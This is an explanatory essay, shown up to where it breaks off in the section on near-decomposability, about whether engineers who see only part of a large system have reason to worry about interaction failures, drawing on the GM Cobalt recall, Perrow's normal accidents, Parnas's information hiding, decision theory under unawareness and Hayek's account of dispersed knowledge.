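# Does seeing only part of a large system give engineers reason to worry about what it will become?

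## What one engineer can see of a large system

An engineer has a partial view of a system when they know one part of it well and the rest only in outline. On a large project, nearly everyone is in that position. The people who design turbine blades for a jet engine don't need to know how the fuel controls work, and a programmer who maintains a shop's payment page may never read the code that prints its shipping labels. Many engineers are well aware of this, and some worry about how the whole will behave when its parts run together, or what years of later changes will turn it into. Engineers and safety researchers disagree about whether a partial view justifies the worry. Those who think it doesn't say that engineers divide up work so that nobody has to see everything, and that a partial view therefore shows little by itself. People also disagree about whether such concern is ordinary professional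 caution or a fringe belief.

The ignition switch of the Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car from General Motors (GM), is an everyday example. The key turned too easily from the running position to Accessory, which stalled the engine and cut the power steering and power brakes. GM's engineers knew about the stalls but did not class them as a safety problem. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014) that the engineers who looked into the stalls in 2004 and 2005 made this error because they did not understand that the airbags would not inflate with the key in Accessory. GM had designed the airbags to turn off in that position so that they would not injure people in parked cars, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*.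 Other people at GM already knew that the airbags turned off, the investigators wrote in a passage quoted in The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*.

The missing knowledge explains only part of the affair. The switch was far below GM's own specification, and the engineer who approved it later authorised a stiffer one without changing the part number, which confused investigators for years. But by Valukas's account, GM's committees kept debating whether a repair was worth its cost because their members did not realise they were discussing a safety defect.

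### Modules and interfaces

Engineers divide a car, or any other large product, into modules, which are parts that one team can design largely on its own. They also agree on interfaces, the rules for what passes between modules, such as a bolt pattern, a maximum load or a data format. The teams build their parts and then join them together. Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale Complex IT Systems*, call this divide-and-conquer assumption the basis of modern engineering.

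The computer scientist David Parnas gave an early account of how to divide software into modules in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He treated a module more as an assignment of responsibility than as a piece of a program. Managers hoped that modules would let separate groups work with little communication, and let a group make drastic changes to its own module without changing the others. Programming techniques of the time already let someone write one module while knowing little of the code in another. Parnas wanted to go further through what he called information hiding, in which each module conceals a design decision from the rest, so engineers see only part of the system by design.

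Hardware projects work in much the same way. *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) describes how Pratt & Whitney designed a large airliner engine, the PW4098. The company divided the engine into eight systems and those into 54 components, with one team for each component. Six other teams had no hardware of their own and were responsible for making the engine work as a whole. Even these teams divided their work by subject. One dealt with rotordynamics, the vibration of the spinning shafts, and another with secondary flow, the air that bypasses the main path to cool and seal parts.

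### Limits of scope, depth and time

"I only see part of it" can describe three kinds of ignorance, and they call for different remedies.

A limit of scope means that an engineer knows their own module but not the others. Someone else has the missing knowledge, or it is in a document the engineer hasn't read. The Cobalt engineers faced this limit, since colleagues could have told them about the airbags. Asking can fill the gap, but only if the engineer suspects there is something to ask about. The problem gets worse as systems grow. Sommerville and colleagues call a system "epistemically complex" when its relationships are fairly stable and understandable in principle, but too numerous for anyone to grasp them all in practice.

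A limit of depth means that nobody, including a part's owner, knows why the part works, so asking colleagues does not help. Software engineers meet a mild form of this during repairs. An early reader of SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, the report of a 2017 workshop on software incidents, described fixing a broken system and then being unable to work out how it could ever have run before the fix, though it apparently had.

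The limit of time concerns what later changes will make of a system, which is what people mean when they worry about what it will *become*. The first electric grid was a handful of lamps on a water wheel in Godalming, England, in 1881. Thousands of people enlarged it over the following decades, and *Magical systems thinking*, in Works in Progress, points out that no single person ever mapped out the finished product. Someone in Godalming could have known every lamp and wire and still have had no idea of a national grid. Sommerville and colleagues argue that some of this ignorance is unavoidable during development, because engineers cannot analyse in advance those relationships between parts that depend on how people use the system and on what surrounds it. They call this "inherent complexity" and think it most serious where several organisations own the parts and each may change its own without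 consulting the others. They consider current software engineering very effective where a single organisation controls everything and inherent complexity is low.

### How possible interactions multiply

Much of the difficulty of seeing a whole system comes from the number of ways in which its parts might affect one another. Take *n* modules. Each can pair with *n* − 1 others, which gives *n*(*n* − 1), but this counts every pair twice, once from each end. The number of distinct pairs is therefore

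*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects, Frederick Brooks used the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for the effort of coordinating each of a task's *n* parts with every other part. Going from ten modules to a hundred raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, a factor of 110. The number of groups of three grows even faster, from 120 to 161,700. The Morning Paper's *STELLA*, a commentary on the workshop report, puts the number of possible states on the order of 2<sup>*n*</sup> if each of *n* components is simply up or down. That is 1,024 states for ten components and more than 10<sup>30</sup> for a hundred.

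These figures are upper limits, since most pairs of modules never interact. For the jet engine, Sosa and his co-authors counted dependencies in each direction separately, because a blade may depend on a vane in a way that the vane does not depend on the blade. The engine's 54 components could therefore have 54 × 53, or 2,862, dependencies. Experts on the engine identified 569, about 20 percent, so each component depended directly on an average of ten or eleven others. If that average held as products grew, the number of actual dependencies would grow in proportion to the number of modules, not its square.

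A list of known interfaces can also be incomplete. The Morning Paper gives an example with three components, where A and C exchange messages only with B. If A and C share storage or a network, either can still slow the other down or starve it of resources, and a diagram of message flows won't show this. The engine teams also reported 74 lines of technical communication between teams whose components had no interface on the experts' list, and some of these led to interfaces that nobody had identified beforehand.

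Teams also did not always discuss the interfaces they knew about. For 220 of the 569 known interfaces, or 39 percent, Sosa and colleagues found no direct technical exchange from one team to the other. These gaps were mostly between groups. In a supplement to the study, *Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure*, they report that teams discussed 81 percent of the interfaces inside their own group and 48 percent of those that crossed into another. Some of the gaps were harmless because teams could get the information through an intermediary, and missing a weak interface typically reduced performance or durability only a little. But two missed strong interfaces did real damage to the programme. One led to overloaded hardware in early development tests. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody found the problem until the first engines had entered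 service.

A study of car development allows a rough estimate of how much such gaps matter. Reliable Plant, a trade publication, quotes the operations researcher Wallace Hopp on the work behind *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*. Managers told Hopp that about 40 percent of their quality problems came from design, and he and his colleagues traced roughly 20 percent of those to inadequate communication. That works out to about 8 percent of all quality problems, enough to matter, though most faults had other causes.

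### The STELLA workshop and Woods' theorem

The 2017 workshop is a better source than a count of interfaces for learning what it is like to be surprised by one. About 20 people met in New York on 14 and 15 March, during the winter storm that gave the report its name. They came from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange operator IEX and Ohio State University, which together formed a consortium to study how engineers cope with complex software. Each company team presented one breakdown of its choice from its own systems, and the others asked questions about it. On the second day the group looked for common themes.

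In one case, a team wanted a single new server for testing, but the automated build failed because the company's stock version of Apache, a program that serves web pages, was incompatible with a new application. Someone changed the installation recipe to fetch the newest Apache. The recipe belonged to Chef, a tool that configures many servers at once, and by default the upgrade went to the whole fleet. Within Chef's regular ten-minute cycle, the new recipe began to spread across several hundred servers, where the new Apache failed to start. Chef staggered its updates, so the site lost servers gradually. This gave the engineers some time, which they would not have had in a tightly coupled system, where disturbances spread quickly and there is little slack. They had to work out how many servers the site could lose while they diagnosed the fault, and some of their monitoring tools had failed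 because they needed Apache too. The site survived because automatic updating was broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

The incident stemmed from a mistaken belief that installing one server could not affect the others. In the other two incidents, as in this one, parts of the system interacted in ways that nobody had anticipated, including its own team, according to SNAFUcatchers. Each time, a minor event set off a weakness that had been present for weeks or months.

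The workshop is good evidence that this happens to experts, but it is poor evidence of how often, because the companies picked the cases, and a team that has to present one breakdown to its peers is unlikely to pick an uninteresting one. The engineers had also resolved all three incidents before any became an outage, using incomplete knowledge that they revised as they went.

The report opens with "Woods' theorem", named after David Woods, the Ohio State researcher who supervised the report. It states that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it falls rapidly. A model here is the picture someone uses to predict what the system will do, and The Morning Paper adds that the agent may be a person or a piece of software. Despite its name, the theorem is an observation from experience. The report doesn't derive it, and nobody at the workshop measured how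 accurate anyone's model was. Arithmetic gives it some support, since an engineer who can keep 45 relationships in mind covers every pair of modules in a system of ten, but less than 1 percent of the pairs in a system of a hundred. If only a minority of those pairs interact, the engineer's share of what matters shrinks more slowly, so whether accuracy falls "rapidly" depends on how densely the parts connect.

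### System-level behaviour, interaction failure and concern

System-level behaviour is what the whole system does in use, including effects that no single part produces. *Complexity and Philosophy* (Heylighen, Cilliers and Gershenson) gives the example of a car, whose weight is the sum of its components' weights but whose top speed is a property only of the assembled car. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019) write in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* that nobody can determine such behaviour by examining each part in isolation. But someone who also knows how the parts affect one another may predict it well, as car designers do with top speed.

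An interaction failure comes from how parts affect one another, and it can occur even when each part meets its specification. The Cobalt is not a pure example, because its switch did not meet its specification. The "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 is a purer one. In about ten minutes the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by more than 600 points, wiping out some 800 billion dollars of market value, most of which returned within minutes. The official inquiry traced the start to one unusually urgent sale of futures worth 4.1 billion dollars, to which automated trading programs then reacted. Sommerville and colleagues stress that software bugs were not the cause. The programs belonged to different firms, and their interactions created conditions that none of the owners or developers had foreseen. Engineers have long known of such failures. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents, writes in a passage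 in Understanding Society's *System safety* (2018) that the American defence community developed system safety as a discipline after problems at interfaces had gone unnoticed until it was too late.

Concern here means thinking that serious harm is more likely than before, and being willing to spend effort checking for it or preventing it. A person can be unsure how a system will behave without being concerned in this sense, because uncertainty does not always make harm seem more likely.

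An engineer can have reason to raise her estimate of a risk without having reason to act on it. Suppose she learns that two modules she had thought separate share a database, and she raises her estimate of a serious failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A test that would certainly catch the fault costs 20,000 dollars. If the failure would cost 50 million dollars, her expected loss rises from 5,000 dollars to 50,000, and the test becomes worth running. If the failure would cost only 1 million, the same change in her estimate raises the expected loss from 100 dollars to 1,000, and on these figures she should not run the test.

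A higher estimate does not determine what kind of action to take, either. The engineers at the STELLA workshop judged it much riskier to intervene in a failing system when they did not know the cause, because a repair might cause new problems. They looked for ways to test a fix before applying it.

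## The case that a partial view is a reason for concern

Nobody seems to have set out in one place the whole argument that leads from a partial view to concern. Sociologists, logicians and economists have each defended pieces of it. Put together, the pieces give an engineer this line of reasoning:

1. She has only a partial view of the system.
2. The behaviour that matters most depends on interactions outside her part.
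3. Nobody else reliably sees the whole.
4. Some of the possible outcomes are grave or hard to reverse.
5. So she has reason for concern.

People who voice the worry often leave the third premise unsaid, although the argument depends heavily on it. The maker of a suspension bridge's bolts doesn't need to know how the deck moves in the wind if a structural engineer has worked that out and told the bolt maker what load to expect. If an engineer puts the chance of a dangerous hidden interaction at 1 in 100, and a competent integration team would catch 95 percent of such faults, the chance that one survives is 1 in 2,000. If nobody is looking, the chance stays at 1 in 100, which is 20 times higher, even though the engineer sees no less of the system than before.

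The third premise can also be partly true. Pratt & Whitney had six teams looking after the engine as a whole and still missed two important interfaces.

The conclusion also does not follow directly from the premises. If an engineer's risk estimate already allows for what she cannot see, noticing again that her view is partial gives her no reason to change it. The argument is strongest against an estimate that covers only the hazards somebody has thought to list.

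### Normal accidents and Three Mile Island

The best-known defence of the second premise comes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist of organisations. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had no background in industrial accidents when a US government commission asked him to help investigate the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He turned what he learned into a general theory and a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984).

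Perrow summarises the theory in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings, so engineers add safeguards such as backups and alarms. Occasionally, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way that designers did not anticipate and training did not cover. The combination gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before anyone can contain them.

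Perrow calls the first property interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or that operators cannot see. A chemical plant has it because engineers use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can appear somewhere unexpected. An assembly line mostly lacks it, and Perrow calls such systems linear.

Perrow's theory applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when part of it fails, people can understand what is happening even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so another teacher can take over a class and a dean can retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants have both properties. Perrow calls their accidents "normal" because they arise from the system's structure, though he stresses that they may be very rare.

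Four things failed at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Perrow writes that the staff could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. Together, they left the reactor losing cooling water while the control room received correct but misleading readings. Pockets of steam in the cooling system made it look too full, so the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency pumps that were forcing water in, which made matters worse. The designers had not foreseen that steam could mislead the operators in this way, or that zirconium, the metal around the fuel, might react with the water. The state governor's adviser heard that this reaction would not happen. More than half the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the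 rest.

An engineer could have known any one of the four items thoroughly without foreseeing this. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's conclusion from the book: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that extra warnings and protections may create new kinds of accident because they add to a system's complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

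Three Mile Island supports the second premise better than it supports Perrow's larger claim that such accidents are inevitable. Perrow concedes that people throughout the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, so we cannot conclude from this case that trying hard would have failed. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, attributes the accident to management failures, especially in passing on information. If he is right, it resembles the Cobalt affair, in which some people knew what others needed to know. High-reliability researchers reply to Perrow more generally that training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level can keep hazardous systems safe. But even if such accidents are not inevitable, an engineer has reason to worry if there is a real chance of one and some reason to think that studying her own part would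 not reveal it.

Perrow also gives a reason to doubt that anyone sees the whole system in enough detail. In a tightly coupled plant, decisions have to come quickly from the centre, because only the people at the top have a complete view of the system's state. But he thinks that only operators lower down can make sense of unexpected interactions between small failures. He found no clear way to combine central and local control without a massive and inefficient redesign. The people at the top may therefore see the whole system but miss details that an engineer assumes they see.

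Perrow is more cautious about the fourth premise than his reputation suggests. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Hundreds of plants with the same potential had existed for decades without a comparable disaster. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad, but the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing each time. Those conditions include an unlucky wind, people living nearby and a lack of warning. Perrow attributes Bhopal to large, avoidable mistakes and does not class it as a system accident. He says the same of Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. So unforeseen interactions are only one cause of disasters, and most dangerous failures do not become disasters.

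### One hundred claims at 99 percent

Even if every engineer on a project is right to trust her own part, the whole may not deserve the same trust. The logician David Makinson described a similar pattern in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), where he imagined an academic author who believes each statement in his new book. Readers have sent the author corrections to his earlier books, so he also believes the new one contains at least one error. Both attitudes look reasonable, yet his beliefs cannot all be true.

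Makinson tentatively answered that each belief is rational on its own, but the collection is not. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change his beliefs to hold a rational set. Nearly half a century later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) treated combining separate conclusions into one as a "lossy" step, which can lose reliability even when each conclusion is sound.

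The 1965 paper contains no numbers, but a short calculation shows how large the loss can be. Take 100 claims, each 99 percent likely to be true, and suppose that they are independent, so that the truth of one makes no difference to the chances of another. The probability that all of them are true is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

If engineers are 99 percent sure of each of 100 independent claims about a system, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is false. To be 90 percent sure of all 100, they would have to be about 99.9 percent sure of each. Pratt & Whitney's engine had 569 known interfaces. If engineers had been 99 percent sure of their claim about each one, and the claims had been independent, they would have had about a 0.3 percent chance of being right about all of them.

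This can happen even if nobody is overconfident. Each owner correctly reports 99 percent confidence, and only someone who combines the reports can see the overall doubt.

However, a false claim does not always cause much harm, and most of the weak interfaces that the engine teams missed caused little. If only 1 in 100 false claims led to serious trouble, the chance of serious trouble from any of the 100 claims would be about 1 percent, rather than 63 percent.

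Engineering claims are also rarely independent, because engineers share tests, suppliers and assumptions. If all 100 claims depended on a single measurement, so that they were all true or all false together, the chance that all were true would be 99 percent. If exactly one claim were always false, the chance would be zero. The figure of 37 percent, which assumes independence, lies between these extremes. But relying on one measurement also creates a 1 percent chance that all 100 claims fail together, and Perrow lists common connections of this sort among the marks of a complex system.

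### Conscious unawareness

The calculation covers only claims that somebody has made. It leaves out the interactions nobody thought of, because nobody could assign them 99 percent or any other figure. A person who knows that she has overlooked some interactions, but not which ones, is in a state of conscious unawareness.

Standard decision theory assumes that a person starts with a complete list of the ways the world might be and learns by crossing items off, so it can't represent someone who is unaware of some possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, point out that the list also gets longer as people discover new possibilities. One of their examples amounts to an interaction failure, though they don't call it that. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants off the patients. The bowls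 kept the ants away, but they also bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors did not know that mosquitoes spread the disease.

Karni and Vierø work out how a consistent person would adjust her beliefs after discovering a new possibility. Suppose an engineer gives a 90 percent chance to a valve working and 10 percent to its leaking. She then learns that it can also jam, and gives that 20 percent. Under their rule, she takes the 20 percent proportionally from the old possibilities, which leaves 72 percent for working and 8 percent for leaking, still a ratio of nine to one. This is the reverse of Bayesian updating, which usually removes possibilities and scales up the rest. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

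In that theory, people always believe their list is complete, however often it has grown. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, drop this assumption by adding an outcome called "none of the above". With two possible actions and two known outcomes, there are 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 ways things can turn out. A third, undescribed outcome raises the number to 3<sup>2</sup> = 9, and five of these involve something the person cannot yet describe. She gives those five a probability. She also gives the undescribed outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad she expects it to be, which is low if she fears the unknown and high if it excites her.

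The economists illustrate this with a captain who has to choose between the familiar sea route from Spain to India, around Africa, and an untried one to the west. Put some numbers on the choice: a safe arrival is worth 100 and a shipwreck 0. On the familiar route the captain expects to arrive with a probability of 80 percent, so it is worth 80. Going west, he gives 70 percent to arriving, 10 percent to shipwreck and 20 percent to something he cannot imagine. If *u* is the value he puts on the unimagined outcome, the western route is worth

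0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2*u* = 70 + 0.2*u*.

He should go west only if *u* is more than 50. Two captains with the same probabilities can therefore choose differently because one dreads the unknown and the other looks forward to it.

A discovery can change people's sense of how much is still unknown in either direction. As explorers mapped the Earth, they had good reason to think that less of it remained unknown. The discovery of DNA's structure answered some questions but raised many more, which left biologists with a greater sense of their own ignorance. Karni and Vierø allow for both reactions, and for no change.

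This work answers one objection, that an engineer cannot coherently worry about something she cannot describe. She can give it a probability and a value and act consistently on both. But Karni and Vierø infer these numbers from a person's choices, so their theory fits an anxious engineer and a cheerful one equally well and gives no way to tell which of them is right. The same is true of "ignorance aversion", which Walker and Dietz define in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (2011) as a dislike of uncertainty from factors one is unaware of.

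### From past surprises to a precautionary rule

In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (2012), the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin try to say when a person is justified in believing that there are possibilities she is unaware of. They first show that she cannot reach this belief by deduction alone. In their model, a person considers only some of the ways events might unfold, and believes a statement if it is true in all the ones she considers. She can never come to believe "there is a possibility I am unaware of", because she is aware of every possibility she checks.

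She can go further by induction. She remembers discovering possibilities she had missed, so she knows the statement was true of her in the past. She has never found it to be false, since nobody can inspect a list of things they have not thought of. Grant and Quiggin count a statement as supported by historical induction if a person believes it was true at some earlier time and does not believe it was ever false. The engineer may therefore conclude that she is missing something now. The test is easy to pass, because one past surprise is enough and no number of years without surprises can count against the statement, so she cannot learn from it how many surprises remain or how bad they will be.

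She also has reason to think she has overlooked something if she can see that each of her colleagues has. This gives some support to the third premise, since the same reasoning applies to the chief engineer and the integration team. But it shows only that each person has blind spots. A project is in trouble when those blind spots overlap, and in the Cobalt affair they did not.

Grant and Quiggin accept that people sometimes have good reason not to expect surprises. If a person has repeatedly noticed unforeseen problems well before they mattered, and her current decision is no more complicated than the earlier ones, the same kind of induction supports the view that she has thought of everything relevant. They call this a "small world", after the statistician Leonard Savage. A technician replacing a familiar pump for the fiftieth time may be in one, but someone joining two large systems for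 the first time probably isn't, because more complicated situations are more likely to contain something that nobody has considered.

None of this yet implies that surprises are bad. In a companion paper, *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) add that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks alone will underestimate the harm from poorly understood choices. This helps connect the engineer's premises to her conclusion. Grant and Quiggin base the expectation of unpleasant surprises on a person's experience of similar decisions, but engineering also offers a more general reason for it. Engineers choose a design because it works as far as they understand it, so an effect they left out is more likely to spoil the design than to improve it. In research, however, Grant and Quiggin note that unforeseen possibilities can be desirable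 and even essential.

Their main example concerns a manager who must approve or reject a project. Suppose it would bring in 10 million dollars, and the only hazard she knows of is a 10 percent chance of 20 million dollars' damage. She expects to gain 10 − 2 = 8 million. Unknown to her, there is a 1 in 5 chance that the site instead has a hazard with a 10 percent chance of causing 600 million dollars' damage, in which case the project would lose 50 million on average. A study costing 1 million would reveal which kind of site it is. By her figures, the study is a waste of money, because she does not know there is anything for it to find.

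| Rule | What the manager does | True expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the known risks | Approves without a study | Loses 3.6 million |
| Strong precaution | Rejects without a study | 0 |
| Modified precaution | Pays for the study and approves only if the site is clear | Gains 5.4 million |

The first figure is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 50 = −3.6, and the last is 0.8 × 8 − 1 = 5.4. Strong precaution rules out any plan that could bring an unpleasant surprise when a safe alternative exists. It rules out even the study, because it might uncover the hazard and leave the manager 1 million worse off than if she had done nothing. Grant and Quiggin find this too conservative. Their modified rule allows a risky plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss, as the study does here.

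These rules make sense only under certain conditions. There must be a safe option that surprises cannot affect. Otherwise precaution may forbid everything, which is why people complain that it points in no direction. Past experience must also give reason to expect unpleasant surprises. The modified rule also needs a fallback with a known maximum cost. Grant and Quiggin prove that this rule beats strong precaution when an unpleasant surprise is less likely than not. Strong precaution beats trusting the known risks only if the project's true expected result is a loss. If the hidden hazard in the example had cost 100 million instead of 600 million, approving without a study would have gained 6.4 million on average, and strong precaution would have forgone that gain.

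The manager cannot do these sums because she does not know about the hidden hazard. By her own figures, a precautionary rule can never raise her expected gain and will usually lower it, so her reason for adopting one has to come from how such rules have worked out in similar cases. Similarly, an engineer who asks for an extra test often cannot show that it will be worthwhile, but she may be able to point to earlier projects where tests of that kind found things nobody expected.

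It also matters who has to pay for the study. Grant and Quiggin consider a company that proposes a project and a regulator who must approve it. If the regulator approves whatever looks safe on current knowledge, the company has no reason to pay for a study, which could only give grounds for rejection. If the regulator rejects projects that nobody has studied, the company needs a study to win approval. On a large project, a review board that won't accept an untested interface gives the team that built it the same reason to test it.

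### Growth and outdated knowledge

Other people will change the parts that an engineer's own part relies on, so what she knows about them will go out of date. Even if she understood every connection when she finished her work, a year later a neighbouring team may have changed a supplier or raised a temperature limit without realising that her design depended on the old one.

This can happen quickly with ten connections, roughly the average for a component in Pratt & Whitney's engine. Suppose each of ten neighbouring parts has a 10 percent chance per year of changing in a way that affects her, independently of the rest, and nobody tells her. The chance that her picture is still correct is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 percent, after one year and about 4 percent after three. If her colleagues report every change that affects her, her picture can stay correct indefinitely. The argument from growth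 therefore also depends on the third premise, in a more demanding form, because someone has to keep watching the whole for as long as people keep changing it.

A system can also outgrow the conditions in which engineers came to trust it. Perrow traces American power reactors to a design from the nuclear navy. The navy's reactors were smaller and safer, and did not have to deliver huge amounts of power continuously for long periods. Electricity companies wanted economies of scale, and Perrow judges that they enlarged the design to an unsafe size. Engineers who knew the naval reactor well therefore knew a different machine from the one the companies built.

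Growth does not always make a system more dangerous. Perrow observes that many systems started out complex and tightly coupled, and that almost all of them became simpler or looser over time. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled when rules on separation and narrow flight lanes kept aircraft out of one another's way, and the jet engine is less complex, in his sense, than the piston engine. But he also points to the growing number and size of risky systems, and to the competitive pressure to run them hotter and faster. An engineer's knowledge goes out of date either way, but whether the danger rises depends on whether the changes add hidden connections and remove slack.

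## The case that a partial view shows little by itself

Nearly everyone who makes anything sees only part of the process, and most of what they make works. If a partial view were enough to justify concern, people would also have to worry about bread deliveries and the supply of pencils. Sceptics therefore say that the argument from a partial view to concern must be wrong or incomplete.

### Pencils and prices

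In *I, Pencil* (1958), Leonard Read, who founded an American free-market institute, has a pencil describe its own manufacture. Loggers cut the cedar in California and Oregon, miners dig the graphite in Ceylon, and the rubbery part of the eraser starts as rape-seed oil from the Dutch East Indies. Read claims that no one on earth knows how to make a pencil, though American factories made about 1.5 billion a year. The president of the pencil company has only a tiny share of the know-how, some of the people who contribute have never seen a pencil, and nobody directs them all.

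Read also describes a line of thought much like the worried engineer's. People notice that they could not run a national mail service alone, and that no other individual knows enough to do it either. Read agrees with both points, but argues that people are wrong to conclude that only a central authority could deliver the mail. Likewise, the engineer can be right that she sees only a part and that nobody else sees the whole, without the system being in trouble.

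In his introduction to Read's essay, the economist Milton Friedman linked it to the work of Friedrich Hayek, who had explained how people can coordinate without an overview. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that an economy depends on facts that never come together in one mind, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for cargo. Official statistics can't capture these facts, because statisticians must combine things that differ in location and quality.

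Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and people who use tin start to economise. They don't need to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of those too, and the adjustment spreads. Tens of thousands of people may respond to a cause that only a handful know. Hayek compares a producer who follows prices to an engineer watching "the hands of a few dials".

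The sceptic can therefore accept that nobody sees the whole system and still deny that this is alarming. Her concern is whether each person receives the few outside facts that bear on their own part. On an engineering project, those facts have to come from interface documents, tests and monitoring, as they come from prices in a market.

But Hayek describes a system in which suppliers can replace one another. He credits the steady flow of goods to constant adjustment, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". If a factory can buy tin from any of ten suppliers, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing in a given month, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion. If a machine needs all ten of its parts, and each has the same independent chance of failing that month, the chance that the machine stops is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65 percent. The people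 involved may know equally little about the whole in both cases.

Markets have also been tested for a very long time. Hayek says that people stumbled on the price system without understanding it and built on practices that had already proved successful. Most failures during that time were small. When a pencil company goes bankrupt, its customers buy from another, and competitors can learn from its mistakes.

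Some engineered systems come close to this. The owners of a large website can give a new version to one visitor in a hundred, watch for errors and withdraw it within minutes. Carmakers hear from many drivers over many years, although GM's committees had reports of the Cobalt's stalls and misunderstood them. Nuclear plant operators have much less chance to learn from failure, because they may not see a serious accident until one does great harm. When engineers have just joined two systems, they have no record of how the two behave together.

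Read's pencil example also doesn't rule out interaction failures in markets. In the Flash Crash, automated traders reacted to one another's sales, and the feedback that normally steadies a market made the fall worse. Prices also leave out damage that nobody has to pay for, so a buyer can't tell from the price of tin that the mine is poisoning a river. Read's example shows that a partial view alone is not enough to justify concern. It is a much weaker reply to an engineer who can also point to grave outcomes, few chances to learn and no substitute for a part that fails.

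### Information hiding

Designers may also intend engineers to have only a partial view, as they do with information hiding. Parnas showed how much difference information hiding makes, using a program that produces an index. The program takes lines of text and makes new versions of each by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so "Small parts fail" also yields "parts fail Small" and "fail Small parts". It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order so that a reader can find a line by any of its words. Parnas thought a good programmer could write the program in a week or two, but he treated it as a large project for the example.

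He divided the work in two ways. The conventional way follows the order of processing, with one module each for reading the text, making the shifted lines, alphabetising them and printing the result, and a fifth to run the others in sequence. The modules work directly on shared tables in memory, so their programmers have to agree on the exact layout, including the packing of four characters into each unit of memory.

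In the other division, which uses information hiding, a separate module stores the lines. Other modules get a character by calling a function with its line, word and character numbers. Only the programmer of the storage module has to know how the text is laid out. This division has the advantage when somebody changes a design decision.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected when divided by processing step | Modules affected with information hiding |
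|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into a unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of shifted lines instead of the lines themselves | Shifting, alphabetising, output | Shifting |
| Alphabetising everything in advance | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

Parnas notes that both divisions could produce identical running programs. How much a programmer needs to know about the rest of a system therefore depends partly on how its designers divided the work, not only on what the program does. In what he calls a subjective judgement, Parnas says that people can understand the first version only as a whole, unlike the second. A programmer who knows only her own module in the second version may know nearly everything she needs.

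This protection depends on the designers' foresight. Parnas tells them to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to hide each one in a module. A change that nobody listed may still affect every module. Even in his small example, Parnas found that he had mistakenly specified the order in which the shifting module would supply its lines. The other modules didn't need that order, and specifying it ruled out a version that produced the lines already in alphabetical order.

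An interface can also leave out something that later matters. Parnas warned that unless programmers used unusual methods to assemble his second version, it might run much more slowly, because the modules would constantly call one another's functions. A list of functions shows what a module returns, but it may not show how long it takes or how much memory it uses. The Cobalt's engineers lacked a fact of this kind about the airbags. Parnas did not think good modules were enough for every system, and he later refused to work on missile-defence software.

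### Near-decomposability

Designers can hide information only if the parts of a system don't depend too heavily on one another. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human decision-making, argued that most complex systems have this property. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he describes them as hierarchies, meaning systems made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, whether or not anyone is in command. A cell in an organ and a paragraph in a book are both parts of hierarchies in this sense.

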